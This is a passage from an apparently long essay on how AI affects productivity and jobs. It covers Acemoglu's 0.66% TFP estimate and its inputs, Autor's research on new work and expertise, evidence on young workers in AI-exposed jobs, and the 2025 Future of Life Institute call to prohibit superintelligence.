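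It is less clear what democratic control would consist of. Alexander raised this difficulty in 2021, when Acemoglu called for "oversight from society and government". Alexander wrote that the sixteenth-century Catholic Church would have been delighted to oversee the printing press, and that China's surveillance state has plenty of government oversight. Acemoglu could answer that neither is a democracy. But democratic governments spy on people too, and voters disagree about jobs, privacy and risk.

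An elected legislature might also choose to race to build superintelligence. Voters who believed that the first country to build it would dominate the others could tell their government to go faster. Acemoglu would have no reason, under his principle, to call that decision illegitimate, but Tegmark would object to it regardless of who made it.

### The quarrel with The Economist

In mid-August 2026, as Acemoglu's book came out, The Economist published an unsigned article calling him the world's most influential economist and "oddly unconvincing". It reported an unnamed economist's view that Acemoglu uses his models "to inform populist policies that have been tried before and failed". The blogger Noah Smith reproduced that passage with some amusement, because the magazine had named Smith as one of Acemoglu's critics.

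Much of the article was about other subjects, including an old dispute over the 2001 paper on colonial institutions that helped Acemoglu, Johnson and James Robinson win the Nobel prize. Critics say that the paper's figures for European settler deaths in each colony are unreliable, partly because the three economists estimated them from the deaths of soldiers and bishops. This is a serious criticism of that paper, but it has almost no bearing on whether self-checkout tills lower wages.

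Acemoglu called the article a "hit piece". In a letter The Economist printed, he objected to the article's use of anonymous economists talking over drinks, according to Habertürk's *Nobel ödüllü Acemoğlu'ndan The Economist'teki eleştirilere yanıt*. He also said the magazine had ignored caveats in his work and quoted the economist Tyler Cowen and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama superficially. A separate review had presented his book as being about AI, although only half a chapter is. He suspected that the magazine wanted to steer attention towards its favourite cause, promoting AI.

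The economist Eran Yashiv noted in *The Economist envuelto en una guerra vergonzosa por la IA* that the article discusses AI only at the end, where the magazine explains that the academic disputes "could end up mattering a great deal" because Acemoglu worries about what AI will do to jobs and democracy. Yashiv added that the chief executive of The Economist's largest shareholder has been on Meta's board since 2025, though he did not claim that the magazine was following orders. This connection doesn't make the criticisms wrong. The most important criticism here is that Acemoglu underestimates how much AI could add to the economy. If he does, automation may be much better for workers than his so-so cases suggest, and delaying it would do more harm.

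## Acemoglu's estimate of what AI adds to the economy

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) in the United States by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. TFP is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Critics who say that Acemoglu underestimates AI usually have this estimate in mind. The investment bank Goldman Sachs had forecast that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to American productivity growth every year.

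### Hulten's theorem

The estimate rests on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When one activity in a competitive economy becomes slightly cheaper, the productivity of the whole economy rises by that activity's share of GDP multiplied by the saving. If restaurant meals make up 4% of GDP and better ovens cut their cost by 10%, the economy gains 0.4%. Cooks may change jobs and prices may shift, but for small improvements these rearrangements add almost nothing. Acemoglu also didn't need to know whether AI replaces a worker or helps her work faster, because the saving counts either way. His formula is

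TFP gain = share of GDP in affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

This is a useful check on excitement about AI, because even a program that does a job perfectly and for free can't add much to the economy if that job is only a thousandth of it.

### From four inputs to 0.66%

The share of GDP comes from two studies. Eloundou and colleagues took 19,265 tasks, such as keeping service records, and asked GPT-4 to judge how much of each one AI could do, including with software that people had yet to build. Acemoglu counted a task as exposed only if AI could do more than half of it. Weighted by wages, the exposed tasks came to 20% of the economy.

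But a bakery that could use a camera to inspect its bread won't buy one if the system costs more than the time it saves. Svanberg, Neil Thompson of MIT's FutureTech group and their colleagues had estimated that companies could profitably automate 23% of the exposed tasks that involve looking at things. Acemoglu applied this percentage to every kind of AI, which left tasks worth 4.6% of GDP. He admitted that this was "not an innocuous step" and said he had no other estimate to use. The 23% is probably his weakest input, because a firm usually has to pay engineers to fit a vision system to its premises, whereas an office worker can start using a language model the day she subscribes.

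The 27% saving is the average from two experiments. Noy and Zhang gave people short writing jobs, such as press releases, and those with ChatGPT finished 40% faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied customer service staff, who resolved problems about 14% faster with an AI assistant, although the best fifth did not improve. In a third experiment, programmers with an AI assistant finished 55.8% faster, but Acemoglu left this out of his main estimate because the task was so narrow and well suited to the assistant.

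These are savings on labour, and firms have other costs. Labour accounts for 53.5% of costs in the industries concerned, so the saving on total costs is 27% × 53.5%, or 14.4%. The whole calculation is therefore

20% × 23% × 27% × 53.5% = 0.66%

### Eggs and coughs

Acemoglu thought that even 0.66% was probably too high, because researchers had tested AI on tasks that are easy for it to learn. He calls a task easy if people can tell whether the result is good and a simple rule connects what they do to that result, as with boiling an egg. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard, because many things might matter and there is no large, reliable record of which diagnoses were right. An AI system then has to learn from what doctors usually do, which tends to make it about as good as an average doctor.

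His research assistant, Can Yeşildere, sorted 500 exposed tasks by hand, and the two men used them, with lists of easy and hard activities, to train a program that sorted the rest. It gave maintaining equipment records a 98% chance of being easy, and interviewing credit card applicants about 10%. Overall, 72.6% of the exposed work was easy. Nobody had measured savings on hard tasks, so he assumed 7% of labour costs, half the customer service figure. After the adjustment for labour's share, that becomes 3.7% of total costs:

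(3.34% × 14.4%) + (1.26% × 3.7%) = 0.53%

The distinction between easy and hard tasks has held up quite well. AI has improved quickly at software and mathematics, where programs can check the answers, and in the 2026 test of AI agents on unpublished research, the agents managed the engineering but not the science. However, the correction for hard tasks makes little difference to the total. If AI saved nothing on hard tasks, the total would be 0.48%, and if it saved as much as on easy ones, the total would return to 0.66%.

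GDP should rise by more than TFP, because higher productivity makes it worth buying more equipment. If the stock of equipment keeps pace with output, GDP gains 0.93% to 1.16% over the decade. If AI sets off an investment boom like those that followed earlier automation, the gain is 1.4% to 1.56%. But people must consume less to fund that extra investment, so Acemoglu regards TFP as the better guide to how much they benefit. In a $28 trillion economy, the 1.16% gain he considers "modest" is about $325 billion a year.

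### Changing the inputs

The table shows how the basic estimate changes with its inputs. Acemoglu tested the inputs in the third and fourth rows himself, and the other rows apply his formula to different values.

| Inputs | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's own | 0.66% |
| Labour's share is 57.6%, the average for all industries | 0.72% |
| 30% of exposed tasks are profitable, because AI gets cheaper fast | 0.87% |
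| Labour saving is 36%, counting the programming experiment | 0.89% |
| 40% of tasks are exposed | 1.33% |
| All exposed tasks are profitable | 2.89% |
| 60% are exposed, half of those are profitable, and the labour saving is 40% | 6.42% |
| AI affects every task in the economy, with a labour saving of 27% | 14.4% |

Acemoglu multiplies his inputs together, so someone who is moderately more optimistic about three of them gets an estimate almost ten times as high. No plausible change to a single input would turn his small estimate into a huge one.

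### What the formula leaves out

*contra acemoglu on ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses why Acemoglu's estimate is so far below those of many other academic economists. It is lower partly because he lists four ways AI could raise productivity but puts numbers on only two: taking over tasks and helping people with the tasks they keep. He leaves out improvements to work that machines already do because he thinks AI mostly affects other work.

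He also leaves out new tasks, although he thinks they could bring much larger gains. He thinks the industry isn't trying to create such beneficial tasks, and that some of the new tasks it does create are harmful. Acemoglu illustrates the harm with a study in which students would pay to keep using Instagram and TikTok, but would also pay to have everyone, themselves included, stop. He calculates that manipulative uses of AI could appear to raise GDP by 2% while making people 0.72% worse off (misprinted once in the article as 0.072%). He calls the exercise very speculative, and it is shakier than he admits, because he divides the worldwide revenues of Google's and Facebook's parent companies by American GDP.

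Science is a bigger omission. Acemoglu mentioned AI's success in predicting the shapes of proteins but did not expect such large advances to affect the economy within ten years. If he is wrong, the total would be much higher, because better science makes everything else improve faster. An extra half a percentage point of TFP growth a year would add about 5% over the decade, nearly eight times his whole estimate.

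AI that does AI research would affect the formula's inputs. Each generation of systems could raise the share of tasks that AI can do, lower the cost of using it and increase the saving, but the formula fixes these values in advance. The model behind the formula allows for explosive growth, because output can be used to build machines that produce more output. If the machines are productive enough, output becomes infinite, but Acemoglu assumed that they are not.

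### Higher estimates

Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points a year would raise output per worker by 16% in ten years. This figure includes the effect of extra equipment, so it can be compared with Acemoglu's 1.16% for GDP, and it is about 14 times as large. Most of the gap comes from the share of work affected. The bank thought AI could automate about a quarter of all work, over five times Acemoglu's 4.6%. With that share, his formula would give 16% if AI saved about 68% of labour costs instead of his 27%. Goldman's ten years also start only once adoption is widespread, while Acemoglu's started in 2024, so both forecasts could be right.

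*AI and Growth* (2024), by the French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, is a better test of Acemoglu's method because it uses the same formula. Aghion and Bunel read the evidence on the formula's inputs more generously than he did and estimated that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to productivity growth, with a middle value of 0.68. That is about 7% over ten years, close to the table's row with three more optimistic inputs. Acemoglu's estimate is at the bottom of their range.

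The consultancy McKinsey forecast that AI and other automation technologies together would add 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points a year to GDP growth in advanced economies. Korinek and Suh, whom Acemoglu also cites, expected GDP to double in ten years in their baseline case, which assumes that AGI arrives. The disagreement in that case is about AGI rather than how much time tools like ChatGPT save workers.

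### The same numbers in 2026

In August 2024 Acemoglu told the American broadcaster NPR that AI would not revolutionise the economy within ten years, unless one counted "a lot of companies overinvesting in generative AI and then regretting it". Shibu reported the interview in *AI Isn't 'Revolutionary Change,' and Its Benefits Are 'Exaggerated,' Says MIT Economist* and wrote that Acemoglu had found AI would affect less than 5% of jobs. This misstates Acemoglu's figure of 4.6%, which is the share of GDP made up of tasks, spread across many jobs, in which AI saves about a quarter of the labour.

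Acemoglu's article came out in a 2025 issue of the journal *Economic Policy*, and he has kept to its conclusions. In June 2026 he gave Fortune nearly the same figures: a TFP gain of roughly 0.55%, about 5% of tasks, and 1% to 1.5% of GDP (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). The meaning of the 5% has become vaguer over time. Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), a Chinese translation of an essay he published that July, describes it as the share of work that AI could replace completely, which is a bolder claim than a 27% saving on the same tasks. In October he called the figure "no more than a guesstimate", according to Business Today.

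His measurements of the saving are based on ChatGPT-3.5 and an older customer service assistant, and he seems not to have published a new calculation with later systems. METR found that models can now complete far longer software tasks. Firms may be slow to use what the models can do, so this doesn't show that the true figure is ten times higher. But keeping the estimate unchanged now needs more justification than it did in 2024.

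Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that for huge gains from automation "we really, really need something close to AGI". His formula partly supports this if "huge" means at least Goldman's figure. At a labour saving of 27%, AI would have to affect more than 60% of all the work in the economy to reach that figure, even with the extra equipment counted. But AI that did half of what an office worker does could raise productivity by several times his estimate without being close to AGI.

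### Small gains and lost jobs

In early October 2026 Acemoglu warned on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that American unemployment could triple within a decade, which seems at odds with his estimate. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Triple Unemployment In Next Decade, Warns Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu*, this was a worst case in which companies and governments do nothing and the country stays on its present course. He said he was very cautious about rejecting technology and did not know what AI would be able to do in 15 years.

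Acemoglu's warning about unemployment tripling could not have come from his 2024 calculation. If unemployment starts at 4%, tripling it means that another 8 in every 100 workers lose their jobs. In the calculation, AI saves 27% of the labour in 4.6% of tasks, or about 1.2% of all labour. Even if AI replaced everyone who does those tasks, unemployment would only about double. The model also assumes that everyone who wants a job finds one, so displaced workers accept lower pay and are never unemployed. In the article, he predicted slightly higher wages on average and small losses for women with little education.

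The worst case therefore requires AI to take over more work than Acemoglu expects, but not to be much better than people at that work. If AI takes over 8% of all tasks and does them only 5% more cheaply, which would be so-so automation on a large scale, the formula gives a TFP gain of 0.4%. That is below even his corrected estimate, although people have lost 8% of the work they used to do.

Whether the displaced workers stay unemployed depends on how quickly other firms hire them. CBS cited Mercor, a company with more than 100,000 freelancers who help train AI, as one example of new work. Acemoglu replied that such jobs were few compared with the people AI would replace, and added, "that's the whole point of automation", according to NDTV's *Unemployment May Triple In US*.

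His two messages are harder to reconcile on speed. In the July essay he wrote that AI's effects would appear slowly, because companies have to reorganise before they benefit. On CBS he said the first phase of the Industrial Revolution took 80 years, while today's change is happening in one or two years, across many sectors at once. He may have meant that AI itself is changing fast while companies adapt slowly, but then workers would have longer to adjust than his comparison suggests.

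### What firms report

Acemoglu noted that fewer than 1.5% of American businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and expected small firms to be slow to follow. Adoption has since grown a lot. In US Census Bureau surveys, the share of companies using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to two August 2026 publications, the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*. A company can use AI without investing in it, so these figures don't measure quite the same thing as the 2019 figure.

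In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This is consistent with Acemoglu's claim, in a post reported by Business Today, that most firms using AI see no real gains.

The gains from AI also shrink before they reach customers in software, the occupation where AI has advanced most. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not keep pace. A company that measured its savings by how much code its staff wrote would greatly overestimate them.

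Acemoglu compares AI to speech recognition, which Weizenbaum had wanted scientists to abandon. In the essay that Huxiu translated, he recalls that the 1997 program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was already 95% accurate, yet consumers got little from it for two decades because of company takeovers, poor marketing and incompatible software. He also quotes the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. But American productivity growth sped up considerably in the mid-1990s, less than a decade after Solow's remark, and stayed high for about ten years.

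National statistics cannot yet settle the argument. American TFP growth often changes by a percentage point or more from year to year, so nobody could pick out an extra 0.07%. Goldman's 1.5 points would be hard to miss if they continued for several years. Their absence so far is evidence against a fast revolution, but it would also be expected if companies were still learning to use a technology that will eventually matter a great deal.

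### Productivity and extinction

Acemoglu chose inputs that describe a world without superintelligence, so it is circular to cite his estimate as evidence that superintelligence is far away, as people sometimes do. He wrote that he could not completely rule out a rapid transformation of the whole economy, even something close to a "singularity", and that his article did not address it.

A technology's contribution to GDP is also a poor measure of its danger. The United States spends well under 1% of its GDP on nuclear weapons, yet such weapons could kill most of its population within hours. An AI system that could break into the computers of power stations might never affect productivity statistics, and a laboratory could lose control of a model before selling it to anyone.

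The estimate has some bearing on when dangerous systems might arrive. Companies are building enormous data centres because they expect huge profits. If the gains stay as small as Acemoglu thinks, investors may stop paying for ever larger models, which could delay superintelligence for reasons unrelated to safety. A government that wanted such a system for its army might keep paying anyway.

The estimate also affects how much risk a society should accept for the sake of AI, and a low one supports Tegmark's position. Suppose AI raises GDP by 1.16% after ten years but brings a 1% chance of killing everyone by then. On average, output would be only about 0.15% higher, even if one counts only output and ignores every year after the tenth. A 1.2% chance of extinction would erase the gain. The pause that Tegmark proposed in 2023 would have given up only part of the gain, since companies could have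 kept selling the systems they already had. Someone who expects a 16% gain would give up much more by waiting, but AI would have to do far more of the work that people do now to produce that gain, and machines that capable are closer to the ones Tegmark fears.

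## Autor's evidence on new work and gradual automation

Acemoglu left new tasks out of his productivity estimate, but his colleague David Autor has spent years measuring them. In the task model both men use, workers keep their share of income only if new tasks appear about as fast as machines take over old ones. If AI permanently stopped new tasks from keeping pace, most people could lose their economic power for good, even if every machine followed its instructions.

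### Finding new jobs in the census

The US Census Bureau lets people describe their jobs in their own words, and its staff sort the answers with an index of roughly 30,000 job titles. When staff repeatedly see a title that doesn't match anything in the index, their managers decide whether to add it. Orville and Wilbur Wright called themselves bicycle merchants in the 1900 census and aeroplane inventors in 1910, but "airplane designer" did not enter the index until 1950.

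In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2023) compared successive editions of the index and discarded titles that only reworded old ones. They estimated that roughly 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles entered the index after 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers. A new title does not always mean a new activity. Restaurants had sommeliers long before the index listed them in 2010, but by then enough people specialised in the work for it to need its own title.

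The 60% is a rough figure. Public census files don't show who holds which title, so the economists assumed that every title in an occupation had the same number of workers. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles were new, they counted 5% of its workers as doing new work. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) instead used people's answers from confidential surveys, and found that 18.3% of workers in 2011–2023 had jobs with titles added since 1970. The old method puts that share at about a third. If it exaggerated the share since 1940 by the same proportion, the true figure would be about 33% rather than 60%. It probably exaggerated less over the longer period, because new titles take time to gain workers.

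### Inventions that create and destroy jobs

"Technician, fingernail" joined the index in 2000, a year after the US patent office granted a patent for a "Method of strengthening and repairing fingernails". An invention like this gives manicurists something new to sell, so Autor and his co-authors call it an augmentation innovation. A wash-and-wear coat patented in 1979 reduced its owner's need for dry cleaners, so they call it an automation innovation.

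The economists sorted every American utility patent from 1920 to 2018 with a program that turns texts into lists of numbers, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. A patent counted as augmentation if it resembled an occupation's job titles, which show what the occupation produces, and as automation if it resembled a government dictionary's descriptions of the tasks the occupation's workers perform. They kept only the closest 15% of matches, and a patent could count as both.

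The fingernail patent matched personal appearance workers, a group that includes nail technicians. Occupations with 10% more augmentation patents gained about 2% more new job titles over a decade. Extra automation patents made no clear difference to new titles, but they reduced employment.

Growing demand for an occupation might attract both inventors and workers, which would make patents seem to affect employment more than they do. Autor and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of patents that followed from technical breakthroughs two decades earlier. The table shows how 10% more patents of each kind changed an occupation's employment growth.

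| | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more augmentation patents | +0.52% | +0.28% |
| 10% more automation patents | −0.28%, too uncertain to distinguish from zero | −0.51% |

On these figures, an occupation with 10% more of both would have grown slightly faster in the earlier period and slightly more slowly in the later one. The economists warned that their measures were too new to prove that automation had sped up. Before 1980, much of the new work was middle-paid work in factories and offices. Since then, most has been highly paid professional work. The next largest share has been in low-paid services such as nail care, where changes in what customers wanted mattered more than inventions.

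### Slow change and poor jobs

From 2018 to 2020, Autor co-chaired MIT's Task Force on the Work of the Future. He wrote its final report, *The Work of the Future* (2020), with David Mindell and Elisabeth Reynolds. They found no convincing evidence that technology was leading to a future without jobs. They expected robots and AI to change work gradually, because machines are expensive and firms take years to reorganise around them.

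They worried more about the quality of jobs. American productivity rose by 66% between 1978 and 2016, but pay for production and nonsupervisory workers rose by only about 10%. Low-paid Americans earned about a quarter less than low-paid Canadians. Canadian firms could buy the same machines, so Autor and his coauthors put much of the blame on American institutions, including weak unions and a low minimum wage.

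The Task Force finished two years before ChatGPT came out. Its argument about slow adoption is similar to Brooks's, and both are weaker for software than for robots.

### When expertise loses its value

Language models made Autor more hopeful about middle-class jobs. He explains why in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024; abstract quoted on the blog himaginary, 2024). Earlier computers made information easier to get, which mostly helped the highly educated people who use it to make decisions. AI can support the decisions too, so people with some relevant training could do part of the work now reserved for elite experts. A nurse practitioner already diagnoses and treats many patients who would once have had to see a doctor, and a good AI program might let her treat more.

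In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argued that automation can raise or lower the value of the work that remains, depending on how much expertise that work requires. Expertise has to be both useful and scarce to earn high pay. In lecture slides from March 2026, Autor and Thompson compared crossing guards, who earn about $36,000 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earn about $137,000. Both jobs prevent collisions, but most people could learn to be a crossing guard in a few days.

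Proofreaders used to spend much of their time checking printed proofs against manuscripts. Digital publishing removed that fairly simple task and left them with the harder task of improving an author's prose. Fewer people were qualified to do it, so wages rose while employment fell, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). GPS had the opposite effect on drivers. It removed the difficult part of the job, knowing the streets, so more people could drive for a living and pay fell. Autor and Thompson found both patterns in American data.

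Some workers would therefore lose out if Autor's hope for the middle class came true. If AI helps nurses do more of what doctors do, doctors' expertise becomes less scarce. If the AI is so good that anyone can use it to do that work, nurses' training loses value too. Proofreaders' wages rose only because machines couldn't do the harder parts of their work, such as improving an author's prose, which language models can now do.

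### The ChatGPT writing experiment

Acemoglu's estimate used the time savings that MIT economists Noy and Zhang measured in an experiment, published as *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Noy and Zhang also reported who benefited and how people used the program. These findings matter more for Autor's argument than the time savings do.

In early 2023 they paid 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, to complete two writing tasks, such as a press release or a delicate email, that took 20 to 30 minutes each. After the first task, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT and learned that they could use it on the second. The other half signed up for an unrelated editing program, so that both groups had to sign up for something. Experienced people in the same occupations graded the work from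 1 to 7 without knowing which group had written it.

People without ChatGPT took an average of 27 minutes on the second task. Those with access took 11 minutes less, and the quality of their work was 18% higher. Weaker writers gained the most. Without ChatGPT, people who did well on the first task also tended to do well on the second (a correlation of 0.41). This tendency was much weaker with ChatGPT (0.14).

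This seems to support Autor, but most users submitted ChatGPT's text with little or no editing, and their editing did not improve their grades. A weak writer who submits a good press release from ChatGPT has not become a better writer, and her employer could get the same text without her. Noy and Zhang chose tasks that needed neither precise facts nor knowledge of a particular company, and they expected AI to save less time and need more human help in real jobs. Zhang told MIT News that the right policy would depend on whether such tools raised the wages of lower-paid workers or of high earners. The experiment could not measure this because it was short and the researchers set the bonuses.

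### Rising tides and crashing waves

Thompson's FutureTech group has since tested whether AI learns to do jobs gradually or in sudden jumps. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, call it a crashing wave when AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at some group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, it gets steadily better at almost everything.

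They turned more than 6,000 tasks from the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations into about 12,000 written assignments. Five language models, from a pool of 41, attempted each assignment, and people with experience of the work graded the answers from 1 to 9. A grade of 7 meant a manager could use the answer without edits. The models reached that standard 60% of the time, did at least as well as an average worker 50% of the time, and did better 27% of the time.

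The evidence for gradual automation is that models' success rates fell only slowly as tasks got longer. If models succeed at 60% of tasks of one length, they succeed at about 53% of tasks that take people ten times as long. With the steeper decline that Mertens and colleagues calculated from METR's data on software and research tasks, the figure would be about 34%. When the decline is steep, a slightly better model can suddenly do tasks that were too long for the previous one, whereas when it is gentle, the new model does a little better at every length. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from about 60% to over 70%.

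The researchers suspect that the slopes differ because METR's tasks have more definite right answers. A program may not run if one line is wrong, whereas a report may still be usable despite a weak paragraph. This explanation seems more plausible than a difference between software and other work, because the slope for computing and mathematical jobs was also gentle in the researchers' own data.

If progress continued at the same rate, AI would do 88% to 97% of these tasks acceptably by 2030. The researchers consider this a fast scenario, because companies may be unable to keep increasing the computing power they use. They also tested only tasks in which GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. Their prompts included all the necessary information, whereas an employee often has to find that information or work out what the problem is.

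Gradual progress could still cause sudden job losses. As long as a program fails three times in ten, someone has to check its work, but a firm may dismiss the checker once failures are rare enough. Something similar happened to telephone operators between 1920 and 1940, as AT&T installed mechanical switches in one city after another. In the 2026 study of new work, Autor and his co-authors cite research showing that a city's operator jobs fell by 50% to 80% within ten years of the change.

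When automation advances gradually across many tasks, workers also have fewer kinds of work to move into. Mertens and colleagues warn that workers who move to writing and office tasks that AI now does badly may not be safe from automation for long. Much of the professional work that has appeared since 1980 consists of such tasks.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already costing people jobs comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford, who study the payroll records of millions of Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. Employment of older people in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The losses were mostly in jobs where people use AI to automate work rather than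 to help them with it, which fits Autor's distinction. By August 2026 the gap had grown to 19%, according to the three economists' *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*

As that title says, they did not find that AI was displacing workers in general. The gap is a difference between groups, so it doesn't mean that AI has destroyed 19% of young people's jobs.

Other economists doubt that AI caused the gap. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and technology companies were already cutting back hiring before ChatGPT came out that November. The Stanford economists partly addressed this problem by comparing workers within the same firm. But a firm that is short of money may stop hiring junior programmers first, whether or not it uses AI.

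In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Martha Gimbel of Yale's Budget Lab and her co-authors found that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, and that some of the change began before ChatGPT. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI and ruled out average effects larger than 1% on pay or hours.

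An average can hide losses among the young, and both studies predate the 2026 models. The evidence so far suggests that AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start their careers but has not yet reduced overall employment.

### If machines could do the new jobs too

New jobs kept people employed because machines could not do them. A mechanical switch could replace a telephone operator, but it could not do the work of a solar electrician. People did each new kind of work until somebody invented a machine for it, often decades later. An AGI would remove that delay for cognitive work. If a company came up with a new kind of consulting job, it could have an AI system do the job from the first day, then run a thousand copies of the system.

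Autor's data cannot rule this out, since they cover eight decades in which no such machine existed, but they do show why the head start matters. In the 2026 study, people in jobs with titles added after 2000 earned nearly 5% more than similar people in older kinds of work. The premium was under 2% for titles from the previous two decades, and it had disappeared for those from the 1970s. A likely reason is that new expertise is scarce only until enough people have learned it, so the premium might never appear if machines could learn it in a day.

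Economists often reply that people would still have a comparative advantage in something. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because her time is worth more in court. Similarly, companies might reserve scarce computer chips for the most valuable work and leave the rest to people. But unlike the lawyer's time, the supply of chips can grow. If a machine does an hour's worth of bookkeeping for 50 cents, employers have little reason to pay a person more. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that if machines kept taking over tasks, wages would fall towards the ever-lower cost of the machines, which might not be enough to live on. They compare this to an argument by the economist Wassily Leontief, who wrote in 1983 that people could lose their role in production as horses did when farmers bought tractors.

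Brooks's evidence about robots suggests that people could keep the physical jobs for decades. But accountants and programmers would then compete for those jobs, which would push down pay.

People may also prefer to buy some services, such as drama therapy, from other people. This reply has some support, because about two thirds of the workers in new jobs have titles that did not arise from new technology. But an AGI could do many of those jobs, such as planning conferences, and they pay only about 1% more than similar older work, compared with nearly 4% more for new jobs that did arise from technology.

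### What Autor says about AGI

Autor takes seriously the possibility that machines will take over nearly all work, but it isn't his main worry. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *AI and Jobs Interview with David Autor* (2026), he said that the United States was running out of workers rather than jobs, and that he was concerned people's expertise would lose its value. A 50-year-old translator, for example, might easily find warehouse work and still lose half her income.

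However, he no longer treats plentiful jobs as a law of economics. In their 2026 study, Autor and colleagues questioned economists' long-standing argument that there will always be more work because people always want more goods, calling it less "ironclad" than it appears. They also described a "radical possibility" in which machines take over ever more tasks until labour's share of income reaches zero. In February he took part in a New York Times discussion called "What if Labor Becomes Unnecessary?", according to the MIT Stone Center. He seems to have published no date or probability for AGI, and to have written little about extinction.

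He recommends preparing for both outcomes, which he calls a "belt-and-suspenders" approach in a podcast described in Issues in Science and Technology's *Planning for the AI Jobs Future* (2026). He says developers should design AI to make people's expertise more valuable, and governments should help those who lose their jobs anyway. In April 2026 he and Acemoglu discussed two ways to provide that help with the comedian Jon Stewart, according to The Singju Post (2026). One was wage insurance, which covers part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. If it paid half, someone who went from $60,000 a year to $40,000 would receive $10,000. This would help the translator only if she found another job. The other was property rights in data, which could let people charge AI companies for using their writing or recordings. That might bring in money even if nobody was hiring,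 for as long as the companies still needed new data from people.

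## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

David Autor wants governments to prepare for machines that could do nearly all human work. Max Tegmark would rather stop companies from building such machines until somebody knows how to control them. On 22 October 2025, his Future of Life Institute called for an open-ended ban on superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*).

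### The terms

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would end only when scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. A short preamble to the one-sentence statement lists concerns ranging from people becoming economically obsolete to extinction.

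| | 2023 letter | 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| What should stop | Training any system more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence |
| For how long | At least six months | Until both conditions hold |
| If nobody can show that it is safe | The pause could still end | The ban continues |
| Who should stop it | Companies, or governments if companies refuse | Not specified |

The ban would last longer than the pause but cover much less. Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, pointed out in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, on his blog thezvi, that the statement's loudest critics mostly don't expect superintelligence within the next few years. If they are right, a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development in that time.

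That depends on the definition, and the institute has used two. The statement is about AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), describes AI that outperforms all humans at "most cognitive tasks". A system that outperformed everyone at six tasks in ten and failed at the rest would meet the press release's definition but not the statement's.

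The conditions are also vague. Neither sets a numerical threshold, and scientists would have to agree that superintelligence "will be done" safely, which partly means predicting how companies will behave. One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met such criteria. Probably very few met them in advance, but people could survive early mistakes with fire and phones.

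Stuart Russell, another signatory, said in the press release that this was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That describes the first condition well, but the second also requires the public's permission, which a company doesn't need to sell a new drug it has proved safe. People could refuse a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe, perhaps because they didn't want machines to make them useless.

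### The MIT signatories

The press release names Daron Acemoglu and Frank Wilczek among the Nobel laureates who signed, and quotes Tegmark as the institute's president. It does not mention Rodney Brooks, Simon Johnson or Autor, but it names only a small fraction of the signatories. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reports more than 800 signatories on the first day, and the Italian news site Key4biz reports that the total later passed 130,000.

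Wilczek's signature is unsurprising, since he had warned about superintelligence alongside Tegmark in 2014. Acemoglu's is harder to explain, because in 2021 he had told people to stop worrying about superintelligence, and in 2026 he still thought AI was far from being a superhuman force. He seems not to have published his reasons for signing, but his comments when he signed another statement suggest one.

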